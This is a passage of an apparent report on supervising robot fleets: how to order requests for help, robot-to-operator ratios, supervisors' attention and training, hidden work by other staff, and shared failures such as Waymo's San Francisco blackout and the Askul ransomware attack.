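Helping robots in the order they asked is fair, but it can waste time. Suppose one person has to help an arm that needs a ten-second click and a carrier that needs a four-minute visit and is blocking two other carriers. If they go to the carrier first, the four machines lose about 16 minutes of running time in total. If they click first, the machines lose about 13 minutes, even though the carrier is holding up more robots.

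The general rule, which Smith published for scheduling in 1956, is to divide the importance of each request by the time it will take and start with the highest result. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a study of software agents that share one person's attention, notes that this means handling requests in order of importance when all answers take equally long. Danger and blocked exits still come first. A site also needs a maximum wait, or a robot with an unimportant problem that takes long to resolve may stand idle all day.

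Olsen and Goodrich describe three ways to direct a supervisor's attention. The software can show each robot in turn, which takes no effort but may leave an urgent case until last. It can show a summary of all the robots and let the supervisor choose, which gives better choices but takes longer as the fleet grows. Or it can calculate which robot needs help most, but it can choose badly. In their example, a score based on lack of progress would keep sending the supervisor to a robot with a broken wheel when the best response is to leave it.

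Software can also learn how to score robots from the supervisor's choices. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) had people look after four simulated robots, few enough to watch all at once, and recorded which one they chose to steer. A neural network learned to give higher scores to robots in the situations people chose. With twelve robots, the software then switched the person to whichever robot had the highest score.

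In trials with a simulated supervisor whose preferences the researchers knew, the network picked the same robot as the supervisor 79% of the time. A simpler network, which learned only whether the supervisor had helped a robot and ignored which others were competing for attention, did so 32% of the time. Twelve people then guided twelve robots through a video-game maze. The robots did significantly better when the software chose which robot to help, and participants found the task easier. An earlier version only highlighted a suggested robot, which tended to confuse people, and they preferred automatic switching.

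The test on real machines was much smaller, with three toy-sized robots and one of the researchers as the operator. The method also copies the supervisor's judgement, including any bad habits. It assumes that switching to one robot takes no more time or effort than switching to another, so it would be most useful where someone steers many robots remotely.

A wrangler, who frees stuck robots in person, has to walk to each one. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell, 2022) describes software that plans routes for a person doing this on a simulated farm. For each stuck robot, the software estimates how much further it could travel if freed, and weighs this against the walking time. It chooses the best route through all the robots worth visiting, sends the person to the first, and plans again at the next step. It also favours robots that have covered less ground, because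 the job isn't finished until every robot has finished.

The researchers compared route planning with simpler rules on five fields, with four to nine robots. With six robots, route planning finished the job 18% to 24% sooner than always going to the robot with the greatest immediate benefit. But it was only 3% to 5% faster than always going to the nearest stuck robot, and it left robots waiting longer for help. A warehouse without special software can probably get most of the benefit by sending its wrangler to the nearest stuck robot, unless another is blocking something important.

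Later work has made the models more detailed. According to *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) worked out when a supervisor can go to the robot with the highest index, a number calculated for each robot separately. Cai and colleagues (2022) scheduled help for robots that could finish alone but would finish faster with a person. Costen and colleagues (2024) had robots bid for help in a way that also tested how good each operator was. Genua and colleagues' ARFA chooses which person gives help rather than which robot receives it.

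*When Should AI Agents Ask?* allows an agent to keep looking for the answer after it has asked. A carrier robot could do the same, and withdraw its request if the pallet no longer blocks its way. Robots should also be slower to ask when the queue of requests is long, because each question then delays others. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a single robot to decide when help is worthwhile, but leaves several robots competing for one operator to future work.

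### Ratios in real fleets

Published ratios can show what is possible, but they don't all measure the same thing. The company figures in the table come from the companies themselves. Cummings and Mitchell collected the military figures from earlier simulations.

| Fleet | Robots per person | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's driverless taxis, February 2026 | About 43 per agent on duty | Roadside crews, depot staff, parked cars |
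| Baemin's delivery robots in Seoul | More than 20 per operator | People who load, charge or retrieve the robots |
| Plus One's picking arms | 20 or more per crew chief | Maintenance staff who clear burst boxes |
| Zhai and colleagues' robots in training | 6 (12 robots, two people) | Engineers who retrain the software |
| Military simulations | 1 to 12 aircraft, or 1 to 8 ground vehicles | Ground crews and mechanics |

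Waymo reported having about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The 70 include a specialist team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer are available for routine questions. But not all the cars are driving at once. The fleet covers more than four million miles a week, so if its average speed is 15 mph, which is a guess, about 1,600 cars are moving at a time, or 23 per agent.

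Miles and rides avoid the problem of parked cars. Waymo's figures work out at roughly 340 miles and 34 rides for each hour an agent is on duty. This is impressive, since a taxi driver covers far less ground in an hour. It doesn't show how often the cars ask for help, which Markey's office tried and failed to find out, or how long they wait for an answer. The ratio may also have changed. By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas and not disclosing how many cars it had in service, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

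Only a fraction of a fleet's staff are on duty at any time. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post round the clock takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and more to cover holidays and sickness. Waymo would need about 300 agents to keep 70 on duty. It also needs people to retrieve, charge and clean the cars, and a depot worker interviewed in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) has found human faeces in the back seats.

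Estimates of how many remote operators driverless cars need depend heavily on how often the cars are assumed to request help. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. Goodall assumed that cars would make one request every 397 hours of driving and that each request would take five minutes. The 397-hour figure comes from how often Waymo's software disengaged during tests in California in 2018. Software can also need a person's advice without disengaging, so the real rate of requests could be much higher.

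Sacra's *Robots per Operator Drive Delivery Profitability* argues that the key measure of a delivery robot business is how many robots one remote operator can safely cover. With one operator per robot, labour would cost nearly as much as human delivery. Baemin's figure is that one operator can oversee more than 20 robots, though staff on an ordinary shift may be looking after fewer.

Plus One's ratio of 20 arms per crew chief is plausible if requests for help are short and rare enough. If each request takes six seconds, a crew chief who is busy 70% of the time can answer 420 an hour, or 21 per arm. An arm making 25 picks a minute would send that many requests if 1.4% of its picks needed help. A buyer whose goods cause trouble in 5% of picks should expect closer to six arms per crew chief.

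The ratio of robots to people is lower in Zhai and colleagues' laboratory partly because the floor operator deliberately arranged objects in ways that often made the robots fail, so that the teleoperator could record how to recover. A production site would arrange objects to prevent failures, and should need fewer people per robot once the software works well.

Military and rescue trials are the least useful guide to how many supervisors a warehouse needs. In the Subterranean Challenge, a contest to search tunnels and caves run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the rules allowed each team only one human supervisor in contact with its robots, so the number isn't evidence that one was enough. Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Autonomy*, describe how their team designed its ground robots and drones to explore by themselves, often beyond radio range, while some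 rival teams relied heavily on the supervisor to coordinate their robots. Two teams with the same number of robots per supervisor could therefore give their supervisors very different amounts of work.

In hospitals, the largest omission from a robot-to-supervisor ratio may be the work of the ordinary staff who load the robots and receive the goods, as they do in Siwek and Świetlicka's model. A hospital could have one supervisor for 50 robots and still keep its nurses and porters busy with them. Total staff minutes per hundred deliveries would include that work and the time the supervisor spends waiting for calls.

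## Designing the jobs of the people who supervise

Supervisors lose concentration when little happens, need time to work out what has gone wrong, and forget skills they rarely use. All three problems tend to get worse as the robots improve. Staffing calculations leave these problems out by treating supervisors as equally alert and capable throughout a shift. A site also has to consider everyone else who helps the robots, because much of that work falls on people who have other jobs.

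### Why people supervise reliable machines poorly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described these problems in industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who see people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. In a parcel centre, for example, the crew chief has to deal with the torn boxes because the robot arm takes only the ordinary ones.

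The operator also has to watch the machine. Bainbridge, citing earlier research on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor the machine instead, but then nobody may notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

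A person who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge reported that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act immediately has no time for this.

Psychologists call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses Mica Endsley's three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Suppose a carrier has stopped in an aisle. The supervisor might perceive that it isn't moving, understand that it lost its position when someone pushed it aside, and predict that it would hit a rack if it restarted. A supervisor who only perceives that the carrier has stopped may restart it.

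According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, a remote agent usually helps a car for only seconds and then returns to a general pool. The next request comes from another car, probably on another street. Agents therefore start nearly every request with almost no background, and the request itself has to include almost everything they need to know.

Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge described how an experienced operator changes a setting with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, because people recall facts more easily when they use them often.

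In the imagined warehouse with 30 robots, supervisors can quickly lose practice as the software improves. If the share of attempts that need no help rises from 99% to 99.9%, interventions fall from 144 a shift to about 14. At two minutes each, they take up about half an hour of an eight-hour shift. A fault that accounts for one in 500 interventions goes from occurring every three or four shifts to about once every seven weeks for a supervisor who works five shifts a week. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

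Her argument is weaker for machines that can stop safely. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and a robot arm that has put down its load can wait while the crew chief studies the picture. Her argument still applies fully to a robot that doesn't notice its own mistake, or to a carrier that has stopped in front of an emergency exit.

### When stepping in makes things worse

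Jiang and colleagues, who found that novices step in early, also measured whether stepping in helped. In each of four simulated tunnel systems, they ran the simulation forward after each person stepped in and compared the area the robot explored with and without the intervention.

People with intermediate or greater experience improved the robot's results significantly. Novices made no significant difference on average, and some made the results worse. In one of the tunnel systems, both novices and people with intermediate experience sent the robot towards a narrow tunnel where it would have trouble.

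In another, the robot did better without human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored. Only a few people noticed and corrected this. The rules may have contributed to the result, because nobody could step in a second time to undo a bad decision.

Novices were also about as confident in their interventions as experienced participants. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 on average, experienced participants at 6.8, and those in between at 4.2. Only 19 people gave ratings, so the averages are rough, but a site shouldn't use confidence to decide who is ready to work alone. A test on recorded stops with known outcomes would be better.

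Even experienced operators sometimes intervene unhelpfully. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared robots working with and without human operators in 16 outdoor search missions. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, the expert operators helped by directing robots to new ground or through difficult terrain, but at other times their interventions were unnecessary or harmful.

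A site can test whether its interventions help. When a robot stops without endangering anyone or blocking anything, the fleet software could delay its request for help by 30 seconds in a randomly chosen half of these cases. If many robots free themselves during the delay, they have been asking too early. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* made a similar comparison in a simulator by replaying 40 situations with and without a person's help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help.

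### How failures change trust

As Sheridan and Hennessy argued, supervisors check a machine more if it seems unreliable. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, studied how different failures affect that impression. They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from −5 (complete confidence in the coin) to +5 (complete confidence in the robot).

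| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds, then gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

People lost the most confidence when the robot visibly struggled. Their confidence did not fall on average when it threw away the flask, and 42% of the people who saw this thought the robot had succeeded. About 30 people saw each version, and the evidence that the types of failure differed in their effect was weak after correction for multiple tests. The viewers also weren't trained supervisors. Still, the results suggest that a robot that smoothly packs the wrong item may seem more reliable than one that drops the right item and asks for help.

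Confidence recovered once people had seen the robot succeed, whatever the earlier failure. A video of a failure followed immediately by a success had about the same effect as a video of a success alone. A robot that corrects its own mistakes can therefore keep people's confidence, but a few good cycles can also reassure a supervisor about a fault that is still there. Supervisors should see error rates from checked samples of finished work as well as the live view.

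### Requests and better alerts

The simplest remedy for fading attention is to let people do something else until a robot requests help. Waymo and Tesla both work this way. According to Tesla's letter, its operators monitor a queue of requests and can connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. Most of Jiang and colleagues' participants, especially the novices, also preferred the robot to ask for help.

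Because robots miss some of their own failures, a supervisor who answers requests should also check a few finished totes at set times, such as ten every hour. These checks will probably work better than watching a screen, because the supervisor has to make a decision about each tote. Bainbridge observed that operators running a plant by hand notice abnormal readings when they need those readings for their work.

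*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* also tested whether a robot can ask for help at better moments. The researchers trained software on 134 simulated runs to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. The robot mostly asked when it was unlikely to make progress alone and help was likely to be useful.

Twenty people then supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area in three ten-minute sessions. They also had to check objects the robot had identified, so they couldn't watch it all the time. One session had no alerts. In another, a fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. The third used the learned alerts.

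| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | not applicable | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned alerts interrupted people less, and the robot explored more. However, participants rated the two kinds of alert as about equally useful, so a site can't rely on supervisors' opinions alone to choose between them. More than a third of the learned alerts still didn't lead to useful help. Alerts came about once a minute, so the experiment couldn't show how people respond after an hour without alerts.

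A supervisor who receives only the hardest requests needs more knowledge to handle each one and has fewer easy cases to practise on. Better alerts can't restore the skills that supervisors lose as a result.

### Practice without sabotaging the robots

Bainbridge suggested keeping operators' skills fresh by letting them control the process by hand for a short part of each shift or, where that isn't practical, having them practise on a simulator. In a warehouse, a remote supervisor could, once trained and authorised, spend part of each week working as a wrangler and learn what a blocked aisle looks like from the floor.

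Making the real robots fail on purpose would be a bad way to keep people alert. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system with artificially increased failures. Deliberate failures could also teach them to assume that a real alarm is a drill. Replays of old failures, clearly labelled as practice, avoid both problems.

Two of the driverless-vehicle companies already train people this way. Waymo plays back recorded events and makes every agent requalify every six months. May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into simulations and discusses them with the person involved. A warehouse could keep a library of 50 unusual stops and have each supervisor work through three a week. Including cases where the right answer is to wait or send a wrangler would also train supervisors not to intervene unnecessarily.

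The exercises shouldn't simply train people to follow a script. Bainbridge found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that people's ability to vary what they do is an asset, and that few of the usual remedies would work without it. The rules for isolating energy should stay fixed, but a supervisor needs some freedom in how to deal with an unfamiliar box.

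Wranglers also need physical drills. Someone who hasn't released a carrier's brakes for two months should practise on an empty carrier in a quiet area before they have to do it outside an operating theatre.

### Shifts, breaks and handovers

Aurora and Tesla organise remote work very differently. Interiano told Senator Markey that Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. They work four days and take three off, then work three and take four off, which averages 42 hours a week including breaks. They must leave their workstations during breaks, and Aurora gives them fatigue training and a way to take time off when tired.

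Tesla's operators typically spend 7.5 hours at their desks, with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch, and work at most five days in a row. May Mobility's agents get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked, as well as a lunch break.

Twelve-hour shifts need only two handovers a day instead of three, which helps because each new person has to learn what is going on. But someone may have to answer a difficult question in the eleventh hour, possibly at four in the morning. Neither letter reports how often people make mistakes at different points in a shift, so it isn't clear which pattern is safer. A site can compare response times and wrong answers between the first and last two hours of its own shifts, separating nights from days.

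The half-hour limit on attention matters most when someone has to watch a robot continuously, for instance in the first weeks of a trial. Two people could then swap every half hour between watching and another task, such as checking stock. The limit doesn't mean that everyone who answers requests needs a break every 30 minutes.

Shifts should also overlap by about 15 minutes so that the outgoing supervisor can tell the incoming one which robots have been causing trouble, which aisles have changed and which requests are still open. On a site that runs three shifts, the overlap adds 45 minutes of pay a day for each post, which the staffing plan should include.

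### The work of people with other jobs

Supervisors and wranglers do only part of the work. Most of the papers that Porfirio and colleagues reviewed described people formally assigned as wranglers, several of whom were researchers looking after their own robots. Porfirio and colleagues say their review needs extending to settings such as warehouses, so it can't show how often ordinary employees do this work.

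A few minutes of robot operation can take hours of preparation. Porfirio and colleagues describe a robot that one of them helped to steer across a stage at a university fundraising event. It needed about four and a half minutes of control on the night and about ten hours of rehearsal, coordination and safety work beforehand. They also warn that the word "wrangler", which suggests cowboys, can romanticise difficult and thankless work.

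Shop workers in Seoul do a lot of unplanned work for delivery robots. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, two researchers spent more than 120 hours in two districts and interviewed people at 15 businesses. A café owner told them that human couriers come in to collect orders, but she has to carry robots' orders outside and load them. Staff also have to check a separate app and split large orders between robots. If they are slow to open a robot's lid, the app keeps beeping and they get a phone call. One worker couldn't keep up while alone at the counter.

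None of these tasks is a robot failure, so an intervention log might not include any of them. A robot can deliver a whole day's orders without getting stuck and still make the day harder for the café's staff.

In factories and warehouses, ordinary workers are often the first to notice when a robot has a problem. *Companies Brought in Robots. Now They Need Human 'Robot Wranglers'* (Young, 2024) describes a 1.4-million-square-foot appliance plant in Georgia with 25 robots. When a robot leaves its mapped area, workers call Scott Samples, the plant's robot wrangler, or text him a picture. He uses the robot's cameras to find it and guides it back. Workers and robots also block each other when both try to step aside in the same direction.

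Samples' job takes most of the burden off his colleagues, who only have to report problems. The burden on staff can be heavier in hospitals. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of hospital robots, found five that reported more work and more errors. In one study, an employee who found robots very unreliable said, "If I want something done, I will do it myself."

Managers tend to be more hopeful. According to *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards*, most nursing managers say that robots can reduce nurses' workload. They may be right about a robot that replaces long walks and needs little loading. But managers don't have to respond to the robot while giving a patient medicine, so the people who will have to respond to it should help judge the trial.

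Many studies don't measure this work. *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities* found that 27 of 69 studies relied on researchers, nursing staff or relatives to help run the sessions. Few examined the effects on professional carers, though two found that operating the robots was a burden. A study can therefore show good results for residents without measuring the extra work the robot creates for other people.

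When workers cope well with a system's shortcomings, a manager might underestimate how much help it needs. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) summarises research by Fox and colleagues at two waste-handling sites. Workers there constantly adjusted, fixed and made up for AI systems that couldn't do everything their suppliers claimed, which Fox and colleagues call "patchwork". They found that temporary fixes became permanent, and that by covering for the technology's shortcomings, workers hid both the shortcomings and their own effort.

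### Skilled jobs or hidden work

The optimistic view is that robots create skilled jobs. Bower (2026), in *Robots don't run themselves*, argues that large deployments need trained operators, technicians and teleoperators who understand unusual cases and can explain them to engineers. Bower's company supplies contract workers, so he has an interest in making this argument, but there is independent evidence, such as Samples' post, that such jobs exist.

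Some of the remote jobs also involve serious training. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote specialists. It offers them benefits and eligibility for a bonus and shares. These signs are promising, but they come from a few companies describing their own jobs, so we can't tell from them what most workers get.

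The pessimistic view is that automation relies on hidden and unpaid work. The Seoul study strongly supports the claim that the work is hidden. It found field staff hiding in nearby buildings so that customers would see a robot working alone, and coming out only when someone had trouble collecting an order. It is less clear that the work is unpaid. A shop assistant earns wages while loading a robot, but if the shop gets nothing for the task, it is paying for part of the delivery.

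Both views can be true at the same site, because they mostly describe different people. A wrangler has a title, training and time for the work, while the packer who frees a carrier twice a day may have none of these. To turn hidden work into a proper job, an employer has to name the person responsible, train them, allow time for the work and let them stop the robot. The employer should also decide whether the extra skill deserves extra pay. Available evidence doesn't show how often employers take these steps.

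### Remote workers' pay, location and monitoring

Remote work makes job quality harder to judge from the site. About half of Waymo's remote agents are in the Philippines, where the company oversees them through contractors. Its specialist collision team is entirely in the United States. None of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey gave a wage for remote staff in its letter, so we can't tell from the letters whether this work pays well in either country.

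Supervising robots from a distance can spare workers night shifts. When it is nine in the evening in Arizona, it is noon the next day in the Philippines, so staff in one country could cover the other's nights during their own daytime. Employers may still be attracted mainly by lower wages. A buyer can ask the supplier where its remote staff work, who employs them and what they earn.

Companies monitor these workers closely. May Mobility records agents' screens, and its managers also watch them work in real time. Tesla's software checks for inattention. Waymo measures whether agents answer correctly and how long they take. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately suspends their certification until they have retrained.

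Some of this is reasonable, since a wrong answer can put people in danger. But a worker who expects to lose the right to work after every mistake may be reluctant to report one. Aurora investigates how an error happened and considers whether its tools or procedures need to change. It also forbids retaliation against staff who report fatigue or a safety concern. These policies should give managers more honest information.

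Bower warns that measuring only speed can make performance worse. A crew chief who has to answer within six seconds may click on a doubtful parcel when they should call someone on site. It would be safer to judge people on a sample of their decisions, including decisions to wait, and to use response time mainly to decide how many staff the site needs.

### Measuring the burden

A site needs to know who stops work to help robots, how often they do so and how many minutes they lose. The table shows one possible shift at the imagined warehouse, with 144 interventions. The wrangler's time includes fitting the locks.

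| Who answered | Interruptions | Minutes helping | Minutes getting back to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote supervisor | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Wrangler | 36 | 324 | 0 |
| Packers | 18 | 27 | 18 |

The 45 minutes that the packers lose between them matters more if most of it falls on one person. If 12 of the 18 interruptions go to the packer whose bench is nearest the charging points, that packer loses half an hour, or about 6% of the shift. With a target of 100 orders an hour, they will finish 50 fewer than expected and may look slow to a manager who sees only the packing figures.

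The fleet software will record most of what the supervisor and the wrangler do, but probably little of what the packers do, so for two weeks staff could mark each interruption on a card or press a button at their bench. An observer should also follow a few shifts, including a busy one and a night one, because people forget to record small favours. The count should include loading, cleaning, app messages and alerts that nobody had time to answer.

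Porfirio and colleagues recommend mapping who will do this work before the robots arrive. The site can then compare the plan with the count. It can also ask staff to rate their workload before and after the robots start. A short questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which produced the workload scores in the alert experiment, would be enough. Staff should be able to answer anonymously.

If the packers are regularly answering requests, the site can send those requests to the wrangler instead, or train the packers and lower their targets to account for the time they lose. Moving the charging points away from the benches might prevent many of the interruptions.

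## Preparing for many robots failing at once

The staffing calculations for the imagined warehouse assumed that its 30 robots need help independently of one another. If so, with two-minute fixes and one supervisor, 13 or more robots would be out of action together for only about one minute in every 54 shifts. But the robots share a power supply, a wireless network and software, and they handle the same goods. If one of these fails or changes, many robots can need help within minutes, and a team sized for average demand can't keep up.

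Extra supervisors help with some shared causes and are useless against others.

| Shared cause | What the robots do | Who can help |
|---|---|---|
| Changed packaging | Ask for help far more often, or all make the same mistake | Extra supervisors, until someone updates the software |
| Faulty update | Ask more often, stop, or misbehave in the same way | Whoever can restore the old version |
| Power cut | Run on batteries, but find doors, lifts and chargers dead | Wranglers and other people on site |
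| Lost network or cloud outage | Stop when they run out of instructions | People on site, because remote staff can't reach the robots |
| Cyberattack | Stop, or follow commands that no employee sent | Security staff, before anyone restarts a robot |

A trivial error can make many robots fail at once. ABC11's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes several delivery robots that blocked a pavement as they left their station one morning. Their operator, Coco, said an error had made them all change route at the same time.

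### The San Francisco blackout

The best-documented case of many robots failing at once involves driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic lights also went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, with no notable trouble for the first few hours.

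Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that the problem began at about 5 pm, when confirmation requests started to far exceed their usual number. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm, told the cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of about two per car. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mistakenly describes the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

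People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. According to SFCTA, one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

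Waymo told the hearing that it hadn't stopped sooner partly because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, so it didn't immediately cancel trips in progress. It also said the utility's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as they started having problems. The timeline supports his view, because traffic signals had been dark for about five hours before the surge, which gave the company time to prepare.

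The software design also contributed, because cars repeatedly sent requests for help with the same blackout. Waymo has since changed its software and operations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and the company has added a system for deciding which problems to handle first. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that staff can mark a region as blacked out, and that Waymo's Chinmay Jain told the hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

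These changes should make another blackout much easier to handle. They may not help as much in an earthquake, which could damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has per car in service, or when it could respond faster.

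An overload can grow in a warehouse or hospital the same way it did with Waymo's cars, and a hospital also has urgent patients to move. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. Robots in a narrow aisle can do the same, so a supervisor may have to free the third in line before the first can move.

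### When requests triple

Suppose a supplier changes a wrapper, and each robot in the imagined warehouse starts needing help every 33 minutes instead of every 100. With all 30 running, they would send 54 requests an hour, but one supervisor who takes two minutes per request can answer only 30.

Since stopped robots send no new requests, the backlog settles when the robots still running send just 30 an hour. Each of them sends 1.8, so

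robots running = 30 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 17

and the other 13 are waiting or getting help. Each stop now lasts about 27 minutes, although the fix itself still takes two. The supervisor works without a pause, and the fleet produces 56% of what it could.

The backlog would take a while to get this bad. On average, about five or six robots would be out of action after 15 minutes, eight after half an hour and 11 after 55 minutes, the time between the start of Waymo's surge and the suspension. If the warehouse switched back to the old wrapper after an hour, the supervisor would still need around 40 minutes to clear the backlog.

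Two supervisors could answer 60 requests an hour, and on average only three or four robots would be out of action. Adding the second supervisor would gain about ten robots' worth of output here, compared with less than one in normal conditions.

### When the systems behind the robots fail

More supervisors can't help when robots are idle because the systems that assign their work have failed. On 19 October 2025, ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment, hit the Japanese office-supplies company Askul. *アスクルが目指すサステナブルなEC物流*, a presentation by 服部, one of Askul's logistics managers, lists ten main distribution centres with highly automated equipment. Askul (2026) reports that the damage centred on its logistics systems and that shipping stopped for about two months.

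*アスクル株式会社のランサムウェア攻撃被害報告書を読み解く* (2025), by the security company Trend Micro, reviews Askul's own account of the attack. The intruder got in on 5 June, more than four months before the attack, using the password of a contractor's administrator account. Askul had exempted that account from multi-factor authentication, and nobody monitored Askul's systems round the clock. The attack encrypted several systems that ran the distribution centres, along with backups in the same data centre, which slowed recovery.

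After a cyberattack, Askul had to take orders by fax. Jiji Press' *Askul to Resume Online Sales in Dec. at Earliest* (2025) reports that trial shipments began in late October with 37 items, such as copy paper and toilet paper, with plans to expand to 237 in November. In December, Askul resumed shipments through its rebuilt system from two centres, with the other eight to follow, according to Adnkronos' *Askul Resumes System-Based Shipments after Cyberattack* (2025). Other retailers that used Askul's logistics, including the operator of Muji, also had disruptions.

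Two years earlier, Askul's *BCP Measures by Distributing the Functions of Distribution Centers* (2023) described how the company spread work over several buildings to cope with bad weather. Spreading work out is a sensible precaution against a flood, but it offers little protection when all the buildings depend on the same systems.

Cloud outages are usually much shorter. In December 2021, a failure at Amazon's cloud business stopped scanners and other equipment in its warehouses, as Data Center Dynamics reported. After another failure in October 2025, GeekWire quoted an anonymous post by an Amazon warehouse worker who had spent ten hours on standby in case the system came back. We can't tell from one post how many sites lost a day, but it illustrates how employers keep paying people while they wait, a cost that's easy to forget.

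*Identifying the Key Vulnerabilities in the Warehouses of the Future* (Rodríguez García, Betts and Ponce, 2025) collects similar cases and draws on interviews with more than 40 specialists. One manager's company stopped work at two warehouses in a single year, once because freezing rain cut the power and once because the internet connection failed. The interviews don't show how common such stoppages are, but dependence on power and networks was among the specialists' most frequent worries.

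### Noticing a shared cause early

The first few requests in a surge look like ordinary ones. If three supervisors each answer two questions about a shiny wrapper, none of them may realise that the whole fleet has a problem. The fleet software should therefore count requests by cause as well as in total.

In the imagined warehouse, the robots normally make an average of three requests every ten minutes. An alarm set at ten requests in that time would go off by chance about once in 19 shifts. But if the wrapper tripled the robots' requests, the alarm would have only about a 31% chance of going off within the first ten minutes.

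An alarm could count each type of request separately, such as failed grips or blocked aisles, and go off when any one type reaches five in ten minutes. If requests were normally split equally among six types, false alarms would be about as rare as before, once in 20 shifts. But nearly all the extra requests in the surge would be of one type, so the alarm would have about a 70% chance of catching it within ten minutes. These figures assume that ordinary requests arrive independently, so a site should check the alarm against a few weeks of its own log.

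Requests for help from different robots are stronger evidence of a shared cause than repeated requests from one robot, which may have a worn suction cup. It also helps to show the supervisor what the affected robots have in common, such as a software version, an aisle, a wireless access point or a supplier's goods. If eight of 30 robots are in trouble and only those eight received an update last night, the supervisor can start by checking the update.

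Counting requests for help can't detect robots that have stopped communicating. Each robot should also send the fleet software a short signal every few seconds, and several missing signals should trigger a separate alarm. That alarm has to reach people without using the failed network, for example through a siren or an ordinary phone. Someone should also watch for outside news, such as a power company's warning or a supplier's notice of new packaging, which may arrive before the first request.

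### Keeping the robots working

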